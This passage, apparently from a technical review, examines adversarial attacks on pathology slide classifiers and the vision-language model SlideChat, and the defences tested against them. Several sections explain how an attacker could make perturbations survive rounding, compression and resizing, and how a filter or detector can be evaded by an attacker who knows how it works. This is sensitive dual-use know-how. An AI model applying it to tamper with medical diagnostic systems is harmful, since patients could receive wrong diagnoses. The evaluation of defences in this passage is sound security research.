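The attack strength is also uncertain. For MIM, an iterative attack similar to PGD, the main results on kidney and lymph node slides exactly match those the appendix lists under 16/255. The appendix's 4/255 results differ, although their stated settings are the same as the main experiment's. One of the two sets must have the wrong label. The results listed under 4/255 still include accuracy losses of 20.7, 36.5 and 47.4 points on lymph nodes, so the mislabelling does not explain the 20% in the abstract.

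FGSM takes only one step, yet it caused the largest loss in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and task, ahead of three iterative attacks. This usually means the iterative attacks were poorly tuned, so the table may understate how vulnerable the models are.

FGSM's success is even stranger given the loss function, which is the squared difference between ẑ and z. On the unaltered tile, ẑ equals z, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. FGSM, as the published formula describes it, would have no direction to follow. The code must have started from a slightly different image, or the signs came from rounding errors or other randomness in the calculation. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot recover from an arbitrary one as an iterative attack can. Adding random noise of the same strength to one tile would show how much of the performance loss came from the attack's design. Wang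 and colleagues included such a control for their pattern, but Liu and colleagues do not report one for theirs.

### False alarms and missed tumours

The lymph node dataset has 239 normal slides and 160 with tumour, so a classifier that called every slide cancerous would be right 40.1% of the time. TITAN's accuracy under FGSM was close to this, at 41.78%. Altering one tile may therefore have led TITAN to call nearly every normal slide cancerous while missing very few tumours.

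A separate test by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They took slides that the models had classified correctly and attacked 16 random tiles from each, one at a time. The attacks succeeded more often on normal slides than on slides with tumour. A classifier that takes the maximum over all tiles is likewise easier to push into a false alarm than into missing a tumour.

In the experiment, altering a normal tile sometimes hid a tumour elsewhere on the slide, which could not happen under a maximum rule. A shift in weight from the tumour tiles to the altered tile could explain this. That remains a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not separate the weaknesses of the feature extractor from those of the aggregator. Comparing the altered tile's weight before and after the attack would test the explanation in aggregators that use such weights.

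### More tiles and stronger changes

For kidney subtyping, the same task as in the TCGA and Aachen experiment, Liu and colleagues also attacked several tiles of a slide together with MIM. All the slides came from TCGA:

| Altered tiles | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.39% | 89.95% | 94.50% |
| 1 | 94.16% | 56.70% | 79.73% |
| 2 | 84.88% | 45.36% | 65.29% |
| 4 | 78.01% | 34.02% | 43.99% |
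| 8 | 71.48% | 33.68% | 26.80% |

About 58% of the slides in this dataset are clear cell carcinomas, so always answering "clear cell" would be more accurate than PRISM after an attack on one tile or TITAN after an attack on four. Attacking eight of 1,000 tiles could change a plain average of tile scores by at most 0.008.

For these models, strengthening the attack on a single tile lowered accuracy much less than altering more tiles did. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 4/255 to 64/255 lowered TITAN's accuracy on the kidney slides only from 81.70% to 76.37%.

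CHIEF was the most robust of the three in most tests, and PRISM was generally the least. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to attack. CHIEF has about 29 million parameters, TITAN 465 million and PRISM 1.2 billion. Three models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in their feature extractors, aggregators and training. On lymph nodes, TITAN lost more accuracy than PRISM despite being the smaller model.

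### SlideChat

Wang and colleagues added their pattern to tiles throughout the slide instead of only a few. They attacked SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers written questions about a slide. SlideChat uses CONCH to extract tile features, and they made a new pattern directly on CONCH. The attacker therefore had full access to the feature extractor, though not necessarily to the language model that uses those features.

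SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell further on the receptor status of breast cancers, from 79.3% to 60.6% for the oestrogen receptor and from 70.4% to 61.2% for the progesterone receptor.

Combining thousands of tiles did not cancel the damage. Averaging removes errors that differ randomly between tiles, but a fixed pattern that shifts every tile's features in a similar direction also shifts the average. The overall fall of 5.1 percentage points is weak support for Wang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the disruptions accumulate over the slide, especially as the pattern was made for SlideChat's own feature extractor.

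The clean accuracies also leave some doubt about how much SlideChat's answers depended on the tissue. In the breast cancer dataset that Liu and colleagues used, 77% of the slides are positive for the oestrogen receptor. If SlideChat's test slides have a similar mix, always answering "positive" would score almost as well as SlideChat did without an attack. The fall to 60.6% would then show that the pattern changed many of SlideChat's answers, but not that those answers were reliable before the attack.

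## Visibility and survival in stored images

Wang and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, added their pattern to tiles that software had already cut from the slide. In a hospital, a pathologist may look at the altered image, and the alteration usually has to survive saving, compression and preparation for the network. Two small observer studies tested what people notice. None of the experiments above tested the whole route from slide file to network, but part of the answer can be calculated.

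### A doctor looking for noise

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues picked three random tiles from Aachen and attacked each with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. A blinded medical doctor sorted the images into "noise detectable" and "no noise detectable". The researchers fitted a separate logistic curve to the answers for each model to find the detection threshold, which was ε = 0.19 for noise computed on ResNet and ε = 0.13 for noise computed on the ViT.

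Such a threshold is normally the strength at which the observer reports noise half the time. The doctor apparently noticed the ViT's noise at a lower strength, perhaps because it lines up in a grid. With one doctor and three pieces of tissue, the difference could also be chance, and another doctor with a better screen might have lower thresholds for both.

If the 50 strengths were evenly spaced, the weakest attack above zero had a strength of about 0.01, nearly seven times the 0.0015 that badly hurt ResNet's performance. The doctor would then never have seen a tile attacked at any of the three small strengths. The claim that attacks at those strengths are invisible is an extrapolation, though a safe one.

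Visibility is a weak reason for setting aside the results at ε = 0.1, where the ViT lost its advantage over the CNNs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues suggest that these attacks may have little practical relevance because 0.1 is "at the threshold for human perception". But both thresholds they measured are higher than 0.1, so the doctor would have missed noise of that strength more often than not.

### A pathologist making a diagnosis

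Foote and colleagues asked a pathologist to diagnose tiles rather than look for noise in them. They chose 20 tumour tiles that their detector classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. They made two copies of each pair of original and attacked tiles, and the pathologist labelled them all using the dataset's labelling rule.

| Set of copies | Originals recognised as tumour | Attacked versions recognised as tumour |
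|---|---|---|
| First | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The detector's own scores on these tiles were 20 and 0, because the researchers had selected them that way. The pathologist did no worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. The two sets of originals were identical, yet the pathologist recognised 17 in one and 18 in the other, so the attack made no more difference than the pathologist's own inconsistency. (The article gives the number of images as 40, but two copies of 20 pairs make 80.)

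Twenty tiles are too few to rule out an occasional effect. Even if the attack had changed the pathologist's answer on none of them, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The test also included no normal tiles, so a pathologist who called every tile tumour would have scored 20 out of 20 with or without the attack. For the same reason, the test could not show whether an attack on normal tissue might make a person see cancer.

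A pathologist can notice noise in an image without changing the diagnosis. The yellow pixel in the attack by Korpihalkola and colleagues stands out, but it would be unlikely to make a pathologist overlook a dividing cell. Foote and colleagues describe their perturbations as "imperceptible to lay humans and trained pathologists alike", but their labelling test showed only that the pathologist's diagnoses stayed the same. They do not report asking whether any tile looked altered. The doctor in the Aachen test looked for noise but made no diagnosis. A study that asked several pathologists to diagnose each tile and say whether it looked altered, with unaltered tiles mixed in, would show how often people notice an attack and how often it misleads them.

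### Changes smaller than one grey level

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attack of strength ε, measured on a 0 to 1 scale, can therefore change a value by up to 255 × ε levels. For ε = 0.0015, that is 0.38 of a level, so a value of 180 becomes at most 180.38. Rounding to the nearest whole number when the tile is saved returns every value to its original level. This removes the whole perturbation, and an 8-bit screen would show the same picture before and after the attack.

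Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not state the scale of ε in their main text. It can't be 0 to 255, because an ε of 0.19 would then be a fifth of one level, and the doctor could not have seen it. But it need not be 0 to 1 either. Software usually normalises each colour channel before passing an image to a network, by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s.

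For networks pretrained on ImageNet, s is commonly about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the attack adds ε after this step, the original pixel changes by only s × ε. The two possibilities give these sizes, in grey levels:

| ε | Applied to values from 0 to 1 | Applied after channel normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 5.7 |
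| 0.13 (threshold, ViT noise) | 33 | 7.5 |
| 0.19 (threshold, ResNet noise) | 48 | 11 |

Rounding removes all three small attacks in both columns. The column with the 11-level threshold seems more likely to be right, because noise of 48 levels covers almost a fifth of the full range, and a doctor looking for it would probably notice it.

PGD's settings could also explain a high threshold. Torchattacks, a software library for such attacks, takes images with values from 0 to 1, and its PGD makes ten steps of 2/255 by default. Those steps can move a value at most 20 levels from its starting point, however large ε is. If the Aachen attacks used similar steps and started from the original tile, the doctor saw fainter noise than ε allowed. The released code should show the scale and the order of the steps.

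### What rounding does not prevent

The result depends on how the software converts fractions to whole numbers. Some programs cut off the fraction instead of rounding, so 180.38 still becomes 180 but 179.62 becomes 179. If the attack moves every value up or down by the full ε, the values it raised return to their originals and those it lowered drop by a whole level. This is equivalent to darkening the tile evenly by half a level and adding the attacker's pattern at a strength of half a level. The stored pattern is about 1.3 times as strong as the one the attacker computed at ε = 0.0015, and almost 8 times as strong at ε = 0.00025.

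Foote and colleagues limited changes to 0.5, right at this boundary, which they describe as the smallest change that alters a pixel value. Whether a change of exactly half a level survives depends on the rounding rule. If halves round up, a pixel raised from 100 to 100.5 becomes 101, but one lowered to 99.5 returns to 100. If halves round to the nearest even number, as in some programming languages, both return to 100, though a pixel that started at 101 changes whether it is raised or lowered. The researchers do not report saving the attacked tiles and classifying them again.

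An attacker can make the change survive rounding by altering pixel values in whole levels. One level is an ε of 0.0039 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 2.6 times the strongest of the three small attacks but still far below either threshold in the table. Rounding removes the perturbations in the kidney experiment, but it does not protect a classifier from invisible attacks. Alhamoud and colleagues defeated an ordinary tumour detector almost completely with a change of two levels.

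The kidney experiment has no results between ε = 0.0015 and ε = 0.1. If ε is measured on pixel values from 0 to 1, that gap runs from 0.38 to 25.5 levels in an 8-bit image. It includes nearly every attack large enough to be stored in an image file but probably too small for a person to notice. Testing attacks of one, two, four and eight levels would show where the ViT loses its advantage.

### Compression, resizing and colour normalisation

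Slide files often use JPEG compression, which rounds more coarsely than an 8-bit file does. Like AdvDrop, it rounds the strength of each wave pattern in a block to a multiple of some number q. If q is 10, the change disappears when an attack raises a strength from 37 to 39, because both round to 40. But raising a strength from 34 to 36 changes the rounded value from 30 to 40, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 10.

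Compression erases most small changes and enlarges a few. Changes to very fine texture are erased most often, because the strengths of that texture are mostly near zero and small additions round back to zero. An attacker who knows the values of q can choose changes that survive, but these must be larger than a perturbation added directly to the network's input.

Resizing can work for or against the attacker. If software shrinks a tile from 512 to 224 pixels across by averaging, each new pixel combines about five old ones. Random changes of one level mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.44 of a level. If the attacker changes all five pixels by one level in the same direction, the new pixel also changes by one level.

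Averaging can also get around the 8-bit limit. Raising two of the five pixels by one level raises the average of all five by 0.4 of a level, almost exactly what ε = 0.0015 allows. If the software keeps the fraction, a file that stores only whole numbers can produce a perturbation smaller than one level. The small attacks in the kidney experiment might therefore be possible through a file, but only if the attacker accounted for resizing when computing them.

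Colour normalisation also removes part of an attack. The Macenko method reduces each pixel's three colour values to the amounts of two stains. A change that looks like slightly more or less of either stain survives, while a change to a colour that neither stain could produce largely disappears. The yellow pixel from the one-pixel attack would probably not stay yellow. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe colour normalisation as part of preparing the tiles, so their attacks presumably came after it and did not have to survive it.

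A direct test would be to save the altered slide to a file, run the hospital's complete pipeline on that file, and count how many predictions change. Success rates published without this test measure how sensitive a network is to changes made after the software has opened and prepared the image. These rates are probably too high for the same small perturbations saved in a slide file, though an attacker who uses larger changes that are still invisible could succeed more often than they suggest.

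### Where an attacker needs access

The smallest change an attacker can use depends on which part of the system they can write to.

| Point of access | Smallest usable change | What the change must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Slide file, in storage or on its way there | One grey level | Compression, cutting into tiles, colour normalisation, resizing |
| Prepared tiles saved as 8-bit files | One grey level | Any later resizing |
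| Preprocessing software or memory | Any ε | Only the steps that follow |
| Model file or stored result | No change to the image | Nothing |

Someone who can alter numbers in memory just before the network processes them can probably also replace the model or rewrite its output, which would be simpler and more reliable than computing a perturbation. An adversarial attack makes most sense for someone who can change images but not the classifier, such as a person with access to the slide archive. That person's changes must be in whole grey levels and still work after the hospital's preprocessing.

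A white-box attacker can compute the perturbation elsewhere, on a copy of the model. Fasulo, Babboni and Omelchenko, who attacked a ResNet-18 that detects metastases, note that model details may be public or may leak.

A hospital could also look for altered images before they reach the classifier. In *Practical Attack and Defense Methods*, Aukeala considers doing this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images and can flag those it reproduces badly. Such a detector generalises poorly and has to be retrained when new hardware or software significantly changes the image quality or colours, so it has the same difficulty with site shift as the classifiers it is meant to protect.

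The harm an attack could do depends partly on whether anyone can check the result. A pathologist can look at the slide and see that the classifier has assigned a kidney tumour the wrong subtype. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues note that nobody can check a predicted response to treatment this way, and that the consequences of a wrong prognosis appear only later. They mention two products already on the market in 2022, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, that predict survival from slides. From public information, they presumed that both used CNNs.

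Their argument for concern is based on what their experiments show is possible. They describe no attack on a pathology classifier in clinical use, and researchers carried out all the attacks on these classifiers described above as experiments.

### Stray tissue

Some disturbances arise without an attacker and remain in stored images. For example, a piece of one patient's tissue can end up on another patient's slide during preparation. Pathologists call these pieces floaters and learn to recognise them.

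Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, tested whether classifiers cope as well. They trained four models that take whole slides as input. Three used placenta slides, one to detect decidual arteriopathy (a disease of the small arteries), one to estimate the length of the pregnancy and one to classify visible lesions. The fourth detected prostate cancer in needle biopsies. The researchers then digitally added random tiles of foreign tissue from other slides to patients' slides and measured the models' performance again. Every model performed worse with at least one kind of contaminant.

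Nobody had optimised these tiles to cause errors, so they represent an ordinary laboratory accident better than the one-tile attacks by Liu and colleagues do. Irmakci and colleagues also measured how much of each model's attention went to the foreign tissue. As in an attack, a classifier with learned weights may give a few stray tiles far more influence than a plain average would.

Contamination also causes an error that adversarial perturbations do not. If a fragment of prostate cancer lands on a healthy patient's slide, a classifier can correctly detect cancer in the tile but wrongly attribute it to the patient. Resistance to small pixel changes would not help, because the cancer in the image is real. The kidney classifier has a related problem because it must assign one of its three subtypes to any stray tissue, even tissue from another organ.

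## Trials of defences

Developers can make a classifier harder to attack by changing how they train it, or by cleaning or screening images before classifying them. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the first approach, training their kidney and stomach classifiers on attacked images, which is called adversarial training.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the limit allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

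min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of l(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. During training, PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum:

1. Take a batch of training tiles and attack them with PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked tiles, with their true labels.
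3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Move to the next batch and compute new attacks, because the weights have changed.

With ten PGD steps, each adjustment of the weights takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

A linear classifier illustrates how adversarial training makes a network more robust but slightly worse on clean images. If m is the score in favour of the true class, the worst change within the limit ε lowers it to m − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum was about 1,505 in the linear example used to explain FGSM, so an attack with ε = 0.0015 lowers a tile's score by 2.26, from 3 to 0.74. If a second set of weights gives the same tile a score of 2.5 but has a sum of only 400, the attack lowers the score to 1.9. Ordinary training selects the first set because its score on the clean tile is higher, while adversarial training selects the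 second because its score under attack is higher.

### Results at Aachen and Bern

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues applied PGD at ε = 0.0015 to the TCGA training tiles, then tested the new networks at the other hospitals. These are the mean AUROCs, with PGD again as the attack:

| Task and network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
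| Kidney, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, ViT | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ViT | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, ViT | Adversarial | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

The kidney ResNet gained 0.503 in AUROC under the strongest attack and lost 0.006 on clean slides, which is less than the standard deviation across its ordinary training runs. The stomach ResNet lost more on clean slides, 0.028, or twice that standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.595 is far better than zero, but it means the model still ranks about four in ten positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

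Adversarial training had less room to improve the kidney ViT. It lowered the model's clean AUROC by 0.020 and made it perform slightly worse under the weakest attack, but better at the two higher strengths. The adversarially trained ResNet beat the ordinary ViT at every attack strength and nearly matched it on clean slides, so adversarially training a ResNet can also protect against attacks this small.

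The networks trained to resist attacks on TCGA tiles also resisted them on tiles from Aachen, so most of the protection must have carried over to the new hospital. Some may still have been lost, since the adversarially trained tumour detector of Alhamoud and colleagues was easier to attack at an unseen hospital than at its training hospitals.

### Whether the developer must know the attack

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that their defences "require precise knowledge of the type of attack used". Their own tile results allow a test of this, because they trained only on PGD at ε = 0.0015 but ran all six attacks on the same 450 Aachen tiles. The table gives success rates before and after adversarial training:

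| Attack | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.0015 | 46.00% → 6.44% | 46.00% → 23.33% | 12.89% → 3.56% |
| PGD, ε = 0.0015 | 50.22% → 6.67% | 45.56% → 20.44% | 14.44% → 3.78% |
| Square, ε = 0.0015 | 24.00% → 2.00% | 15.78% → 7.56% | 3.11% → 0.90% |
| FAB, ε = 0.0015 | 44.44% → 6.67% | 56.44% → 39.33% | 12.00% → 3.78% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.0015 | 48.67% → 6.89% | 56.89% → 41.56% | 13.33% → 3.78% |
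| AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 | 54.89% → 62.00% | 58.00% → 47.56% | 55.78% → 54.22% |
| AdvDrop, setting 60 | 55.78% → 75.78% | 70.00% → 51.56% | 45.11% → 64.44% |

Training on PGD attacks cut the success rates of PGD, FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack against ResNet by a factor of about seven, and that of Square, which uses no gradients, by a factor of twelve. Against the ViT, the success rates of all five attacks fell by a factor of three to four. The developer therefore did not need to know which algorithm the attacker would use.

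The protection from adversarial training depended on the size and kind of change to the image. ResNet and the ViT gained no useful protection against attacks at ε = 0.1, far above the strength used in training, or against AdvDrop, which coarsens the image instead of adding a faint pattern. AdvDrop's success rate rose after adversarial training, though some of the changes counted as successes may be from one wrong subtype to another. The conclusion about "precise knowledge" is correct only if "type of attack" means the permitted changes rather than the search method.

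After adversarial training, ResNet and the ViT came close together. At ε = 0.00025, AutoAttack succeeded on three ResNet tiles and four ViT tiles, and at ε = 0.0015 on 31 and 17. The ViT had the lower rate in 17 of the 23 comparisons between the two. (The article gives 9 out of 24, apparently counting only those in which the ViT also beat BiT.)

BiT remained much less robust than ResNet and the ViT. If AutoAttack counts only tiles that the network first classified correctly, as its rates for the ordinary networks suggest, its results at ε = 0.1 imply that ResNet classified at least 279 clean tiles correctly, BiT at least 214 and the ViT at least 244. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack would then have made wrong at most 11% of ResNet's correct answers, 7% of the ViT's and 87% of BiT's.

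Weak training attacks could explain BiT's result. Training used PGD, which had already seemed poorly tuned against the ordinary BiT. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the network learns to resist weaker ones instead. Consistent with this explanation, BiT's resistance to PGD improved much more than its resistance to FAB, which has no step size to tune. Training BiT again with a better-tuned PGD would show whether the explanation is correct.

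### Dual batch normalisation

Many CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Such a layer turns a value h into

γ(h − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the training images, and the network learns γ and β. Adversarial training can upset this step. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean tiles and 4 on attacked ones. With equal numbers of both, the shared mean is 2, which suits neither group.

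Dual batch normalisation keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images but uses the same filters for both. At test time, the software must pick one set of statistics even though nobody knows whether the image has been attacked.

At Aachen, the ResNet with dual batch normalisation had a clean AUROC of 0.946, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 0.960 (p = 0.58). Its standard deviation over five runs was 0.028, three times the ordinary network's, so the test could easily miss a real loss of this size. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report that dual batch normalisation protected well against PGD, but no better than plain adversarial training.

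### Noise, filters and denoisers

Retraining a large foundation model on attacked images takes a lot of computation, so several groups have tried to neutralise the attack by altering the image instead. Liu and colleagues added uniform random noise of at most 1/255, or one grey level, to every tile of a slide. On the kidney and lymph node slides, the noise made their attacks less effective, and the models kept their original performance.

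That result is surprising, because random noise would do almost nothing to protect a linear classifier. If every weight in the linear example were 0.01 or −0.01, the noise would typically move the score by about 0.01, while an attack with ε = 4/255 moves it by more than 20. The defence can only work if the attacks were so finely tuned to the exact pixel values that a small disturbance spoiled them. An attacker who expected the noise could average the gradient over many random draws and find a change that works under most of them. Liu and colleagues describe no such attack and call their work on defences preliminary.

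Wang and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes fine texture and keeps broad shapes, in front of seven foundation models. It largely restored the accuracy that their universal pattern had destroyed, but it blurred the tissue. They express the blur as a lower numerical aperture, the property of a microscope lens that limits the detail it can resolve. Their three filter settings reduced the aperture to about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. With green light, the finest repeating detail that survives these settings is about 2.2, 5.6 and 11 micrometres across, compared with 1 micrometre in the unfiltered tiles. A lymphocyte's nucleus measures roughly 7 micrometres, so the strongest filter erases single nuclei. Wang and colleagues consider this loss of detail clinically unacceptable.

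The researchers then computed a new pattern on one of the seven models, with the filter included in the calculation. This pattern was still faint, but it passed through the filter and substantially lowered the accuracy of all seven models.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The reversal follows from what an attacker is trying to do. A filter g placed before a network f makes a new classifier, f(g(x)). An attack computed on f alone shows only whether an old perturbation survives the filter. The relevant search is

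max over δ of l(f(g(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Suppose a tile has a score of 1, and an attacker can shift that score by 5 using fine texture and by 2 using broad patterns. The filter completely blocks an attack that relies on fine texture, but an attacker who knows about the filter can use broad patterns to lower the score to −1. The filter weakens the attack, but the tile's classification still changes.

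Keeping a defence secret is a poor substitute for testing it against an attacker who knows how it works. Hospitals buy the same software, developers publish their methods, and an attacker who can submit images may discover the defence by trial and error. If a defence includes a step without useful gradients, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while searching for an adversarial image, as AdvDrop does with rounding. Adversarial training passes this test more readily, provided the tester computes the attack on the adversarially trained network.

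A defence can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Wang and colleagues tried robustness tokens, which are extra learned inputs that a ViT processes along with the squares of a tile. The tokens hardly affected accuracy on clean tiles. Under the original universal pattern, they raised UNI2-h's accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Virchow's from 24.5% to 19.9%. Prov-GigaPath's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 9.96%, about the level of guessing among nine tissue classes.

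Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, built a denoiser into a prostate cancer grading model that treats a slide as a network of connected tiles. The model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean slides and 77.9% when half of the slides had been attacked. Its drop of 3.5 percentage points was larger than the drops of 2.9 to 3.1 points in three comparison models without the denoiser, so its lead over them came from higher accuracy on clean slides rather than better resistance to attack.

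The attack was also weak. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues used FGSM to compute it from a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs instead of from the model under test. Attacking 10% of the slides lowered their model's score by 2.7 points, and attacking 50% lowered it by only another 0.8. If the attack were causing the losses, they should have grown roughly in proportion to the number of slides attacked. Variation between training runs may explain much of the drop.

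Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no attacker can get around. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a tile, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one class wins with probability p above one half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. But changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour tile by ε has an L2 size of 388ε, so the guarantee covers such changes only up to ε of about 0.0008. That is a fifth of one grey level, and it takes noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels to secure it. The CAMELYON17 tests that found transformers more sensitive to structured changes also tried this method, along with adversarial training and an artefact detector, which flags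 tiles that look damaged or altered.

### Detecting attacked images

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise tiles altered by attacks like theirs:

| Detector | Attacked tiles recognised | Clean tiles passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 million parameters | 99.66% | 98.69% |
| 17.42 million parameters | 99.78% | 99.52% |

These rates are per tile, so on a clean slide with 9,500 tiles, the smaller detector would raise about 124 false alarms and the larger one about 46. A pattern added to the whole slide would still stand out, because almost every tile would trigger an alarm. An attack on one tile, like those of Liu and colleagues, would be indistinguishable from the false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested their filter against an informed attacker but report no such test of the detectors.

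The proposed response to an alarm is to rescan the glass slide. If the new image passes, someone probably altered the stored file. If it also fails, the laboratory scans a slide known to be clean to find out whether the scanner or the patient's slide is at fault. This check is easy because the original tissue is still available.

Babuc, in *DAPHne*, describes a detector that needs no attacked images for training. It gives each image the score

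S(x) = α · g(x) + (1 − α) · (1 − c(x)),

where g(x) is the normalised size of the loss gradient, c(x) is the probability of the predicted class, and α sets the balance between them. A high score means that the classifier is unsure and that small changes to the image would affect it strongly. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores on clean validation images, so about 2% of clean images cause a false alarm.

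DAPHne detected 84.6% of FGSM attacks at ε = 2/255, 89.8% of PGD attacks at 4/255 and 92.3% at 8/255. It also detected 81.6% of images altered by a generative network, which had no fixed limit on pixel changes. A detector based on low confidence alone caught 62% to 71% of the FGSM and PGD attacks and 42% of the generative ones.

One dataset has 4,049 pictures of single cells from cervical smears, and the other has 76 lesions from colonoscopies, so a 15% test share is only about 11 lesions. Neither dataset contains tiles from whole-slide images. Babuc also did not test the effect of changing hospitals. A new stain or scanner could make a classifier less confident on clean slides and push many of them over the threshold.

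An attacker who knows how the detector works can also evade it by continuing the attack until the classifier is very confident in the wrong class. This shrinks 1 − c(x) and usually the gradient of the loss for that class. The standard attacks in the test evidently did not do this, since the detection rate rose with ε. Babuc leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

### Training against site shift

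A hospital is more likely to encounter images from an unfamiliar scanner than an adversarial attack, so a defence against both would be useful. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology foundation models, without diagnostic labels, to make them robust to differences in staining and scanning, and published the results in July 2026.

Fine-tuning made the features of Phikon-v2 cluster less by hospital and more by tissue, as Filiot and colleagues intended. They measured how well groups of similar features matched the hospitals and the tissue using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospital and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for tumour versus normal tissue. The test slides came from five hospitals whose slides were not used in fine-tuning. The average PathoROB robustness index of the ten models rose from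 0.72 to 0.87.

The study did include an attack, though only as one column in a wider benchmark. Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *THUNDER*, measure how far a model's performance on test tiles drops after a PGD attack, so a lower score is better. All ten models improved, and their average drop shrank from 35.3 to 26.2. A selection shows how uneven the gains were:

| Model | Robustness index | Drop under PGD |
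|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 31.1 → 7.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 35.7 → 23.2 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 40.6 → 28.6 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 31.0 → 24.1 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 32.0 → 29.3 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 41.9 → 38.8 |

All ten models improved against attacks after training against site shift. This is unlikely to be chance, so the training does seem to give some protection. But the size of a model's gain against site shift hardly predicts the size of its gain against PGD. The rank correlation between the two across the ten models is only about 0.15, and Phikon-v2 improved most against site shift but second least against PGD. Most of the models also remained easy to attack.

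Virchow2's result needs checking because its drop shrank by three quarters, while no other model's shrank by much more than a third. The model may have become much more robust, or fine-tuning may have left PGD with gradients too small to follow. Filiot and colleagues used mixed-precision arithmetic for this benchmark, which increases the second risk because it stores some numbers with fewer digits. Running the gradient-free Square attack on the fine-tuned model would distinguish the two explanations.

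Adversarial training has not been shown to protect classifiers against differences between hospitals. It slightly lowered performance on clean slides from other hospitals in the kidney and stomach tasks and in Alhamoud and colleagues' tumour detection test.
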